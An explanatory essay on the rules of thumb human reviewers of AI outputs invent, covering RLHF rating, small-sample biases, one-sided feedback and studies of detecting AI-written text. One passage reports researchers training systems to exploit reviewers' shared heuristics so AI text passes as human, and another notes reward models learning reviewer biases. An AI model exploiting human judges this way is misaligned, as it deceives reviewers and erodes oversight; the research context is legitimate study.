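# The rules of thumb human reviewers invent when judging unexplained AI outputs

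## Who reviews AI outputs, and what they cannot see

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge their outputs, and people who use those systems at work also judge the outputs before relying on them. A reviewer is anyone who labels, grades, approves or rejects AI outputs. Researchers more often write "annotator", "rater" or "labeler".

Most AI outputs that reviewers judge come without a reliable account of how the system produced them. Someone reading an AI-written paragraph about drug dosages cannot tell whether a figure came from a source or merely sounds right. Reviewers also seldom find out later whether their verdict was correct. They still have to decide, so they rely partly on rules of thumb they invent themselves. Those rules can affect how a model behaves, how good its developer thinks it is, and which of its answers reach the public.

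### Three kinds of review work

Some reviewers compare or rate answers to produce training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The researchers compared the workers' choices with their own only in retrospect, and found that the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where random choices would give 50%.

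Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several formats for human judgments, including five-point ratings of single answers, graded scales from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Much of the paid work now goes through specialist vendors. Buyer and vendor agree on long instruction documents full of corner cases and priorities, and the verdicts arrive in weekly batches. In a typical six-week contract, the buyer hopes to see the data improving the model by week four or five. Any improvement reflects a whole batch of verdicts, so reviewers can't learn from it whether a particular choice was right.

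Verdicts of this kind feed a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first uses them to train a reward model, a second model whose job is to give any answer a score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is

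P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, while keeping it close to the original model. The reward model learns from the reviewers' choices but never receives their reasons. If reviewers tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, even if nobody intended it to.

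Language models now supply much of this feedback. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and one from a model at less than a cent. Companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage, but some of the research Lambert surveys supports sending only the difficult items to people and the rest to models. Human reviewers would then see mostly the cases that are hardest to judge.

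Other reviewers grade outputs to find out how good a system is, and some projects let them take much more care than others. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts saw a work request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, some by people and some by models. They ranked the work and wrote detailed justifications, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The unlabeled work also contained clues to its source: OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. A grader who recognized the style could have judged the maker instead of the work. There was no answer key, so the results depended on the experts' verdicts, which could be checked only against each other.

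Google's contract raters without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws when the company's chatbot was still called Bard, with some deadlines as short as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSNews. Raters for Gemini, Bard's successor, at one time had instructions to skip any task for which they lacked "critical expertise", according to Android Authority. Google later asked them to rate the parts they understood, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Google said in its defense that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is a fair point, but under the new instruction a rater who cannot follow the chemistry in an answer still enters a rating, based mostly on presentation.

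These raters may not know what their ratings are used for. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* recounts a Guardian interview with a rater who felt pressed to work faster on answers about chemotherapy and imagined a patient with bladder cancer reading them. Google replied that ratings help measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. A reviewer who believes a patient will read the answer has reason to be stricter than one who believes the rating will only be averaged with others.

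In the remaining kind of work, people approve or reject single outputs in use, as when a lawyer checks an AI-drafted clause or a support agent decides whether to send a suggested reply. They usually have nothing to compare the output with, and their instructions may be just a company policy and the ordinary standards of the job. *GDPval* estimates the cost of a version of this arrangement, in which an expert asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, tries again if it falls short, and eventually does the job by hand if no attempt is good enough. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do the task unaided and 109 to review a model's attempt. Every minute of checking reduces the time saved, so the person approving the work always has a reason to check less.

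Reviewers who approve outputs for actual use may eventually learn of an error they let through, when a customer complains or a contract fails. But they almost never learn that an answer they rejected was good, so someone who rejects too much can go on for years without finding out.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as an AI system's abilities increasingly exceed its overseer's. They worry, among other things, about confident wrong answers that survive human scrutiny, and they want AI systems to help people check outputs.

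### Why instructions cannot cover every case

Reviewers sometimes invent their own rules because their instructions were left vague on purpose. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They hoped that varied judgments from many people would be about as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

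OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with InstructGPT, an early model tuned by RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments. They wanted labelers who would extend the researchers' preferences to new cases, whereas Anthropic, on Coyne's reading, treated its workers as independent sources of evidence. Anyone running a review process should know which they want, because a reviewer who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake under OpenAI's approach but may be doing the job well under Anthropic's.

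Even OpenAI's labelers had to interpret their instructions, which included making sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could judge this by company policy, the community's standards or a personal sense of the words. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional workers with detailed instructions follow them or their own values.

Buyl and colleagues tested how well a long list of principles settles which of two chatbot answers is better. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each of 21 principles favored, for every pair in two public datasets of human safety judgments, one of them built from the harmlessness comparisons of Anthropic's crowdworkers. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favored opposite answers. For example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts, and a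 list of principles alone does not settle which should win. In other pairs, no principle favored either answer. Rewriting the list mostly trades one problem for the other, because adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts, while narrowing the principles reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs undecided.

Where the principles agreed, the human verdict went against them in 29% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14% in the other dataset. These figures should be read with some caution, because the workers were not working from those 21 principles and GPT-4o's reading of a principle is itself a judgment.

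Buyl and colleagues compare the reviewer to a judge, who also has to weigh conflicting principles. Judges build up precedent slowly, with time for review and correction, whereas a reviewer who clicks on one of two answers usually records no reasons. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every such choice, even one that looks easy, involves interpreting the request, deciding which principles bear on it and ranking them if they conflict.

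Better questions help reviewers agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall verdict. Some of the disagreement evidently came from people weighing the two qualities differently, but most of it remained after the questions were split.

### Reviewers' rules

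A reviewer's rule is a rule of thumb that a reviewer applies but that isn't in the written instructions. It usually depends on a cue, an observable feature of the output such as its length or a cited source. A typical rule is "Reject anything that doesn't name a source." The reviewer may be able to state the rule or may be unaware of it, and it may be based on a handful of early cases in which the reviewer happened to learn the truth.

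People often confuse three questions about such a rule: whether it is valid, whether reviewers share it and whether it is stable. In an invented example that helps separate them, ten reviewers each accept or reject 200 AI-written answers a week. One answer in five contains a factual error, and reviewers rarely learn whether a particular answer was correct. Each reviewer therefore sees about 40 faulty answers and 160 sound ones a week, and could be right 80% of the time by accepting everything.

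Validity is about whether the cue predicts the quality the reviewer is supposed to judge. Suppose one of the ten reviewers rejects every answer without a source, and that 60% of the faulty answers and 15% of the sound ones lack a source. The rule catches 24 of the 40 faulty answers and rejects 24 of the 160 sound ones. The share of accepted answers with errors falls from 20% to about 11%. The reviewer's accuracy is still 80%, the same as for accepting everything, so whether the rule is worth having depends on how much worse it is to release a faulty answer than to reject a sound one. If only 5% of sound answers lacked a source, the same rule would be right 88% of the time, which is good for a check that takes a few seconds. Rules of thumb can therefore be accurate, but the reviewer cannot calculate how accurate without knowing which answers were faulty.

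A rule is shared if most reviewers apply it in the same direction, and idiosyncratic if colleagues doing the same work do not apply it. A shared rule is not necessarily valid. If all ten reviewers reject unsourced answers, they will agree with one another whether or not sources have anything to do with accuracy. A reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the other nine may be the only one checking the facts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. For human feedback, that can hold only to the extent that reviewers' rules are idiosyncratic, because a rule that everyone shares is a bias.

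Stability concerns whether the same reviewer applies the same rule next month. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many verdicts are unstable because people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often make up a preference on the spot. They draw on a 1964 survey study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent reviewers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the old majorities depended heavily on people who contradicted themselves, but it doesn't prove that the new ones were right.

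A reviewer can give the same verdict every time and still be measuring something other than what the designers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on.

Each question needs its own test. Analysts can give one answer to several reviewers to see whether they share a standard, and show it to the same reviewer again, unannounced, to see whether that reviewer's standard has held. To find out which cue reviewers rely on, analysts can estimate it statistically from many verdicts, a method called policy capturing. Testing validity requires mixing known-answer items, unmarked, into the ordinary work. This check takes the most effort because someone must first establish the correct verdict for each item.

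## The first cases a reviewer sees

A new reviewer may get a few worked examples before starting and a supervisor's comments on the first day's verdicts. After that, the reviewer rarely learns the correct answers, so whatever they noticed in those early cases can become a rule that lasts for months. People also tend to read much more into a few cases than those cases show.

### Too much faith in small samples

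Even people with statistical training make this mistake. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The psychologists had to estimate how likely it was that another 10 subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result.

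The median answer was about 85%. A much more reasonable answer is 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%. The first experiment had a test score (z) of 2.23. If the effect is that large, the expected score shrinks with the square root of the number of subjects, so 10 subjects should give about 2.23/√2, or 1.58. This is just below the 1.645 required in the second test, so the second experiment will succeed slightly less than half the time. If there was already reason to doubt the effect, the chance is lower still.

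Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake belief in the "law of small numbers." The law of large numbers guarantees that a very large random sample will closely resemble its population, and people who make the mistake expect the same of small samples. Another of their questions is closer to a reviewer's situation because it involves many features at once. They described a study of 100 people that found 27 significant correlations among 20 variables, and asked how many would be significant again in a repeat with 40 people. The median guess was 18, and Tversky and Kahneman considered 8 to 10 generous.

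The respondents were also quick to explain surprises. One question was about a student who repeated an experiment and got a weaker result in the same direction. The most popular advice was to look for an explanation of the difference, although chance could easily have produced it. Reviewers can protect their rules in the same way. A reviewer who believes that short answers are careless can explain away a correct short answer by deciding that the question must have been easy.

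Those psychologists had no financial incentive to be accurate. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) gave 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court and 308 Berkeley students a better chance of winning money for more accurate guesses about simulated flips of a fair coin. On average, participants put the chance of heads at 44–50% for the first flip and at 32–37% after nine heads in a row, though it is always 50%. They evidently expected even a short run of flips to balance out.

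Belief in the law of small numbers looks like a common error, but many people avoid it, and it looks smaller than earlier studies suggested. The median answer stayed at about 50%, and 44% of the Berkeley students gave exactly 50% every time. Participants were also fairly accurate about how often ten flips would produce a given number of heads. The financial incentives turned out to be weak, so the experiments don't settle how people would do with a lot at stake.

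*Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) models mathematically how this expectation of balance leads to hasty conclusions. Rabin's believer treats successive results as draws from a small urn without replacement, and so expects each faulty answer to make the next one less likely. Suppose a reviewer thinks tax law is equally likely to be an "ordinary" topic for a model, with half of its answers faulty, or a "bad" one, with three quarters faulty. The first two answers are both faulty. The probability of this is 1/4 on an ordinary topic and 9/16 on a bad one, so the correct chance that the topic is bad is 69%. A believer who imagines an urn of four answers calculates 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the ordinary topic and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for the bad one, and arrives at 75%.

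The exaggeration is modest here, but it adds up when people compare many sources. Rabin shows that someone who sees two results from each of many equally good financial analysts will conclude that some are talented and others aren't. A reviewer who has seen two answers on each of twenty topics could likewise conclude that the model is good at some topics and not others, even if it is equally good at all of them.

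### How often a useless cue fits by chance

Even a reviewer with perfect intuitions about coin flips could form a useless rule, because an AI output has so many features that some will fit the early cases by chance.

Take six starting cases, three good and three bad, and a yes/no cue that has nothing to do with quality and is present half the time. The answer might contain a numbered list, for example. The cue separates the cases perfectly if it appears in all the good ones and none of the bad ones, or the other way around. Each of those two patterns has probability (1/2)^6, or 1/64, so together they have probability 1/32. That sounds reassuringly small, and for a cue chosen in advance it is. But a reviewer can notice length, lists, links, dates, apologies, exclamation marks and dozens of other things. With 50 such cues, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one separates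 the cases perfectly is

1 − (31/32)^50 ≈ 80%.

With twenty cases, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. This makes twenty look like plenty, but reviewers don't usually demand that a rule be right every time. If they are satisfied with a cue that fits at least 80% of the cases, they need more:

| Starting cases | Chance that at least one of 50 useless cues fits every case | Chance that at least one fits 80% or more |
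|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 45% |
| 40 | practically zero | 0.9% |

Even if a fifty-first cue always separated good answers from bad, the reviewer couldn't identify it from the six cases, because on average one or two of the useless cues would also fit all six.

Long answers tend to contain more links and lists, so 50 features may amount to far fewer independent ones, and no reviewer examines them all with equal care. Both facts lower the chance that a cue fits the cases by accident, but reviewers can combine cues ("long answers without links"), which raises it. The exact percentages matter less than how quickly they fall as a reviewer sees more cases.

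The same arithmetic explains why reviewers who see different cases find different rules. If ten reviewers each start with their own six cases, about eight of them will have at least one useless cue that fits perfectly. But for any two reviewers, the chance that some cue fits both sets in the same direction is only about 1 in 40. Some cue is equally likely to fit the two sets in opposite directions, so that one reviewer learns to trust numbered lists, for example, and the other learns to distrust them, though neither rule ever failed in training.

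If all ten reviewers start with the same six cases, they all see the same accidental cues. They are then more likely to adopt the same rules, and a manager who looks only at agreement among them would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

### Finding the pattern one expects

Reviewers are more likely to settle on an accidental cue that already seems like it should matter, and they can see a pattern in it even where none exists. Psychologists call this illusory correlation. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) recounts the experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman that established it.

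In 1967 the Chapmans asked clinical psychologists which features of a patient's drawing of a person went with which traits. Of the clinicians, 91% associated unusual eyes with suspiciousness, and 82% associated a large or emphasized head with intelligence. Earlier studies had found that these signs did not indicate the traits. The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had assigned the statements at random, so the drawings contained no information about the traits. The students still reported the same connections as the clinicians, including the one between unusual eyes and suspiciousness. In 1969 the Chapmans got a similar result with inkblot tests.

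The clinicians agreed because they shared the same associations before they saw any patients. They presumably had different patients, so beliefs drawn from accidental patterns in their own cases should have differed. Reviewers' rules can therefore come from accidents in the early cases, which tend to produce idiosyncratic rules, or from common expectations, which tend to produce shared ones.

Training in the subject does not necessarily help. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham that paired the scale names of a well-known personality questionnaire with descriptions of behavior, again with no real connection between them. Undergraduates reported a false connection for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire did so for nine. Knowing more about a field gives people more ideas about what ought to go together, so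 expert reviewers may also see false connections.

People also tend to count the wrong things. To find out whether a cue is related to errors, a reviewer has to compare four numbers. In the invented example from the first section, where 40 of a week's 200 answers are faulty, suppose a reviewer suspects answers that contain numbered lists:

| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| With a numbered list | 24 | 96 |
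| Without one | 16 | 64 |

One answer in five is faulty in each row, so lists are irrelevant to whether an answer is faulty. But 24 of the 40 faulty answers contain a list. According to Watts and colleagues, people pay too much attention to the cell where both things occur, because those cases are memorable and fit what they expected. A reviewer who remembers the 24 faulty answers with lists and forgets the 96 sound ones will think experience has confirmed the rule.

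### Checking only where errors are expected

A reviewer who suspects a cue could look for more evidence, but people often look only where they expect to be right. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many assumed the rule was something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason said yes each time, because the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. These people could have learned that their guess was too narrow by proposing a set they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3.

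Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this habit is often sensible, especially when the thing one is looking for is rare. Take the reviewer from the first section who distrusts answers without sources. Checking ten unsourced answers will turn up about five errors, while checking ten sourced answers will turn up only about one, so a reviewer with an hour to find errors should spend it on the unsourced answers. But 16 of the week's 40 faulty answers do have sources. A reviewer who never checks sourced answers won't find out that the rule misses these errors, and can go on believing that a source guarantees a correct answer.

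Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), reviewing research on decision making, reported that most attempts to get people to look for contrary evidence had failed, though one had some success.

They also summarize an argument by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer about why people learn less from experience than they assume. Students in a classroom know that there is something to learn and what it is, and someone tells them whether they have learned it. People learning from experience may have none of these advantages. A reviewer who has approved AI summaries for a year may not suspect that there is anything left to learn. Even a reviewer who suspects it may study the summaries' wording when the problem is what they omit. A month without complaints could mean that the reviewer has improved, or that no reader compared the summaries with the originals.

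### Why rejected answers keep a bad rule alive

Feedback that covers only the accepted answers is one-sided, and it can protect a rule that has no value at all.

Suppose one of the ten reviewers in the invented example rejects every answer that begins by restating the question. Suppose also that 40 of the week's 200 answers begin this way, and that doing so is unrelated to accuracy. The reviewer is in effect rejecting 40 answers at random. On average, 8 of the rejected answers are faulty and 32 are sound, while 32 of the 160 accepted answers are faulty and 128 are sound.

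Suppose the reviewer now learns whether each accepted answer was sound, which is far more feedback than most reviewers get. Of those 160 answers, 128 were sound, and that 80% looks respectable. But the reviewer never learns that 32 of the 40 rejected answers were sound too. Overall, the reviewer judged 136 of 200 answers correctly, or 68%, while accepting everything would have been right 80% of the time.

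The reviewer's record on accepted answers would look respectable under almost any rule. Even in the worst case, where all 40 rejected answers were sound, 75% of the accepted ones would be sound too. Under the rule about missing sources, which has some value, the figure is about 89%. The reviewer can't interpret these figures without knowing that 80% of all the answers were sound, and can't learn that from feedback on accepted answers alone.

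Einhorn and Hogarth analyzed this problem in 1978, using the example of employers who never find out how rejected applicants would have done. Their mathematical model combined the quality of a person's judgment, the share of cases that are good to begin with, the share the person accepts, and the effect of acceptance itself on the outcome. They found that under a wide range of conditions, people could learn to be confident in poor judgment and stay confident.

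Accepting a case can change how it turns out, because people treat accepted cases differently. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. If good service increases tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can tell who will tip well. He could test this by giving some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service, but he would risk losing money. A support agent who polishes the AI drafts that look promising and sends the others back is in much the same position. The polished drafts do well with customers, and the agent credits the original choice of drafts.

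Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, offer a general way to tell when experience will mislead, which is to compare the setting where a person learns with the setting where they use what they learned. In a kind environment, the two settings match closely, apart from random error, and feedback is plentiful and accurate. In a wicked environment, the settings differ systematically. In one example, a physician in early 20th-century New York predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues and was invariably right, because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

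Several of the mismatches they list also occur in review work. In one, the learner sees only the selected cases, as with the accepted answers above. In another, the pool of cases changes without the learner's knowledge, as can happen when a developer updates the model. A reviewer whose rule was quite accurate for the old version may have no reason to doubt it until something goes visibly wrong.

More experience doesn't fix a systematic mismatch. A reviewer who accepts 160 answers a week for five years will see about 40,000 accepted answers and still know nothing about the rejected ones. Hogarth and colleagues add that people usually assume what they have seen is representative, and that even someone who knows cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them.

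One-sided feedback probably also affects which rules last. In Rabin's model, an investor who drops a financial analyst after a bad start never learns that the analyst was average, but an investor who keeps one after a good start eventually finds out, so harsh first impressions last longer than generous ones. If review work follows the same pattern, reasons to reject should outlast reasons to accept. A reviewer who wrongly trusts some kind of answer will eventually hear about the errors if anyone reports them, but a reviewer who wrongly rejects that kind of answer gets no feedback to correct the mistake.

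### When a reviewer's intuition deserves trust

Experience can still be useful. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give an unusually credible account of when it is, because they started from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgments were often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

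"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation has to contain valid cues, meaning features that predict the outcome, and the person has to have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns met both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Experts making long-range political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They fail the first condition, since nobody has found cues that predict such events reliably.

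How much practice people need depends on the task. Chess masters are thought to need about 10,000 hours, while a child learns to distinguish dogs and cats after seeing far fewer than a thousand examples. A few cases can be enough if the cues are obvious and someone supplies the right answer each time.

Reviewers often judge outputs that contain reliable signs of error, but don't get the feedback they need to learn those signs. There may well be features that distinguish an invented drug dosage from a real one, but a reviewer who never learns which dosages were invented cannot discover them. Other parts of the same job are much easier to learn. A reviewer who runs a piece of code sees at once whether it crashes, and can become good at predicting that. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm among professionals. An auditor may be good at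 checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A manager should therefore ask which judgments a reviewer has had the chance to learn, since years of experience with one kind are little evidence of skill at another.

Asking reviewers how sure they are won't show whether their rules of thumb are right. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt able to predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of insight into each candidate remained just as strong. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell whether an intuition is correct from how it feels. Confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, so a few early cases that all point the same way can make a reviewer very confident.

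They claim that rules of thumb deserve less trust than intuitions built on experience with good feedback, not that the rules are usually wrong. In review work, a rule therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Choosing the cases and checking the results

The organizer of a review process can usually control which cases reviewers see first, though not what they notice in them. By the arithmetic above, six cases are far too few to rule out accidental cues. Twenty are enough to rule out almost any cue that fits perfectly, but ruling out those that fit most of the time takes about forty. Forty cases take a morning at five minutes each, but a full working week at an hour each, which is how long the expert comparisons in *GDPval* took. In that situation, the organizer will have to use fewer cases and choose them more carefully.

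An even mix of good and bad answers in the first cases also makes an irrelevant cue much less likely to separate the two by chance. If one answer in five is faulty, six cases drawn from ordinary work will typically include just one bad answer. Suppose a friendly opening line appears in 80% of answers, regardless of their quality. The chance that it perfectly separates five good answers from one bad one is about 1 in 15, usually because the bad answer happens to lack it. With three good and three bad answers, the chance is about 1 in 120. Reviewers given an even mix should be told the real error rate so that they don't expect half of their ordinary work to be faulty.

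An organizer who can guess which cues will tempt reviewers can do better by choosing cases where those cues mislead. If people are likely to trust answers with sources, the set should include a faulty answer with several sources and a sound one with none. But some cues have real, if limited, value. If sources appeared equally often in the set's good and bad answers, reviewers would learn to ignore them, even though checking for a missing source would catch 24 of the 40 faulty answers in the invented example. It would be better to show the exceptions and say how common they are.

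Organizers can also choose whether to give all reviewers the same cases or different ones. A common set costs less and makes reviewers easier to compare, but it exposes all of them to the same accidental patterns. With different sets, those patterns vary between reviewers, and the organizer can use the resulting disagreements to notice rules that a common set would have hidden. A reasonable compromise is to use a common core and give each reviewer some additional cases. Explaining why each verdict is correct should help too, and a later section covers the evidence on feedback.

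Even with a good starting set, someone still has to audit both the answers reviewers later accept and the ones they reject. User complaints reveal only the errors in accepted answers that someone noticed and reported, and nobody learns anything about the rejected answers unless they are audited. An auditor can take a random sample from each group and compare the error rates. For the reviewer who rejects answers that restate the question, about 20% of the answers in each group will be faulty, which shows that the rule is useless. For the reviewer who rejects unsourced answers, about 50% of the rejected answers and 11% of the accepted ones will be faulty.

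These audits also need samples large enough to avoid the law of small numbers. Among ten rejected answers, about two should be faulty under the useless rule and about five under the useful one, but chance could easily hide the difference. With thirty, an auditor who counts a rule as useful when more than ten of the rejected answers are faulty will misjudge each of these rules at most about one time in twenty. A reviewer who rejects 40 answers a week produces enough for such an audit in one week, if somebody keeps the rejected answers.

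## What reviewers take as signs of a good or bad output

Reviewers who cannot check whether an answer is correct can still look at its wording, length, sources and tone, and sometimes its reasoning. The validity of these cues is easiest to measure when people guess whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

Experiments in which people guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text show unusually clearly how people choose their cues, because the researcher always knows the right answer. But few reviewers guess authorship as part of their job, and a text isn't good just because a person wrote it.

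### Guessing who wrote a text

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. The participants read self-descriptions like those posted on job, dating and home-rental sites, and said which ones they thought an AI had generated. In the three main experiments they were right 50–52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Paying them for accuracy (51.6%) or telling them after each judgment whether they were right (51.2%) made hardly any difference.

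Their verdicts weren't random, though. Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, which suggests that they shared some rules. Many said that family stories, first-person writing or a warm tone meant a human author. Grammatical errors divided them, since some blamed a poor AI and others a fallible person. People's accounts of their own judgments can be wrong, so the researchers also estimated statistically which features went with a verdict of "AI" and which went with actual AI authorship:

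| Feature of the self-description | Odds that participants called it AI-generated | Odds that an AI had generated it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical errors | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person writing or family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Participants were right to suspect nonsense and repetition, but they gave repetition far too little weight. Their rules about grammar and long words were backwards, and their rules about first-person writing and family were useless.

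Jakesch and colleagues also asked a separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers whether the texts were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A simple formula that labeled a text as AI-written whenever at least a third of its raters reported either fault was right 58.8% of the time. The formula had some advantage over a single reviewer because it pooled two or three people's ratings of each text. Still, people could evidently see the useful signs when asked about them directly, but used them poorly when judging whether AI wrote the text.

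The researchers then tested whether an AI system could exploit these rules. They trained programs to predict participants' verdicts, used them to produce AI-written self-descriptions intended to seem human, and showed these to new participants. People judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the self-descriptions that humans had written. The programs correctly predicted individual verdicts only about 58% of the time. A system can therefore gain a lot by exploiting a rule that has a fairly weak influence on each verdict, as long as many people share it.

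The AI models in those experiments are now several generations old, but the same cues have turned up since. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), readers of diabetes advice took emotion and writing style as signs of a human author, but the AI-generated advice contained both. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that readers who were asked about the source of news text gave human and AI-generated text almost the same scores, even when the AI was a small model that anyone can download.

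Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Experienced running coaches often couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written a half-marathon training plan. Coaches know what makes a good plan, but they may have had little chance to learn how AI plans differ from human ones.

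### How some people learned to tell

Some people are very good at detecting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, began by giving five freelancers 60 non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four either did not use AI or did not use it for writing. They identified 57% of the AI-generated articles and mistook about half of the human-written ones for AI, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, classified almost all the articles correctly.

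The researchers recruited four more people like the fifth and gave this group of five experts another 240 articles. These included articles by other models, paraphrased articles, and articles that a model wrote with instructions to avoid detection. The experts' majority verdict was wrong on only 1 of all 300 articles. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

The expert freelancers' rules were more specific than the nonexperts'. Nonexperts suspected any fancy word, while the experts looked for particular words that models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Nonexperts thought that people write more grammatically than AI, but the experts knew that people make more mistakes. Nonexperts also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, which is a bad rule for judging journalism.

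The most likely reason the experts' rules were valid is that they had learned them from cases where they knew the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft and then edits it knows that ChatGPT wrote the draft, so they see correctly labeled examples every working day. But the experiment doesn't prove that experience was the cause, because the researchers also selected people for accuracy. They tried out ten candidates with the right background, and six failed one of the two entry tests. The later rounds are still a fair test of those who passed, but a manager who hires someone because they use AI every day shouldn't expect the same results.

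How well the experts' rules worked also depended on which model had written the text. One expert, who relied heavily on overused words as a sign of AI writing and had no experience with Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly labeled 30% of the human articles in that round as AI-generated. Another expert caught at least 87% of the AI-generated articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% in the next round, when they came from OpenAI's o1-Pro. That model often used contractions and colloquial phrases, which the expert took for signs of a human author, as many participants in the 2023 experiments had. In the last round, when o1-Pro had instructions to sound human, the expert caught none of its articles.

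The majority verdict stayed correct despite these failures because the experts used different rules. One noticed that the invented people in AI-generated articles were often called Emily or Sarah, another checked whether quotations sounded natural, and others looked for lists of exactly three examples. When one expert's rule failed on the o1-Pro articles, the other four were using cues that still worked.

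A Czech experiment gives better evidence that feedback can make such rules more accurate, because it randomly assigned who got feedback. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest.

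Without feedback, participants relied heavily on readability. Their odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when the human passage was the one they found easier to read, presumably because they assumed that people write more readably than machines. With feedback, the odds were only about 3.4 times as high. Participants without feedback were least accurate, below 50%, when they were most confident, whereas high confidence went with high accuracy among those with feedback.

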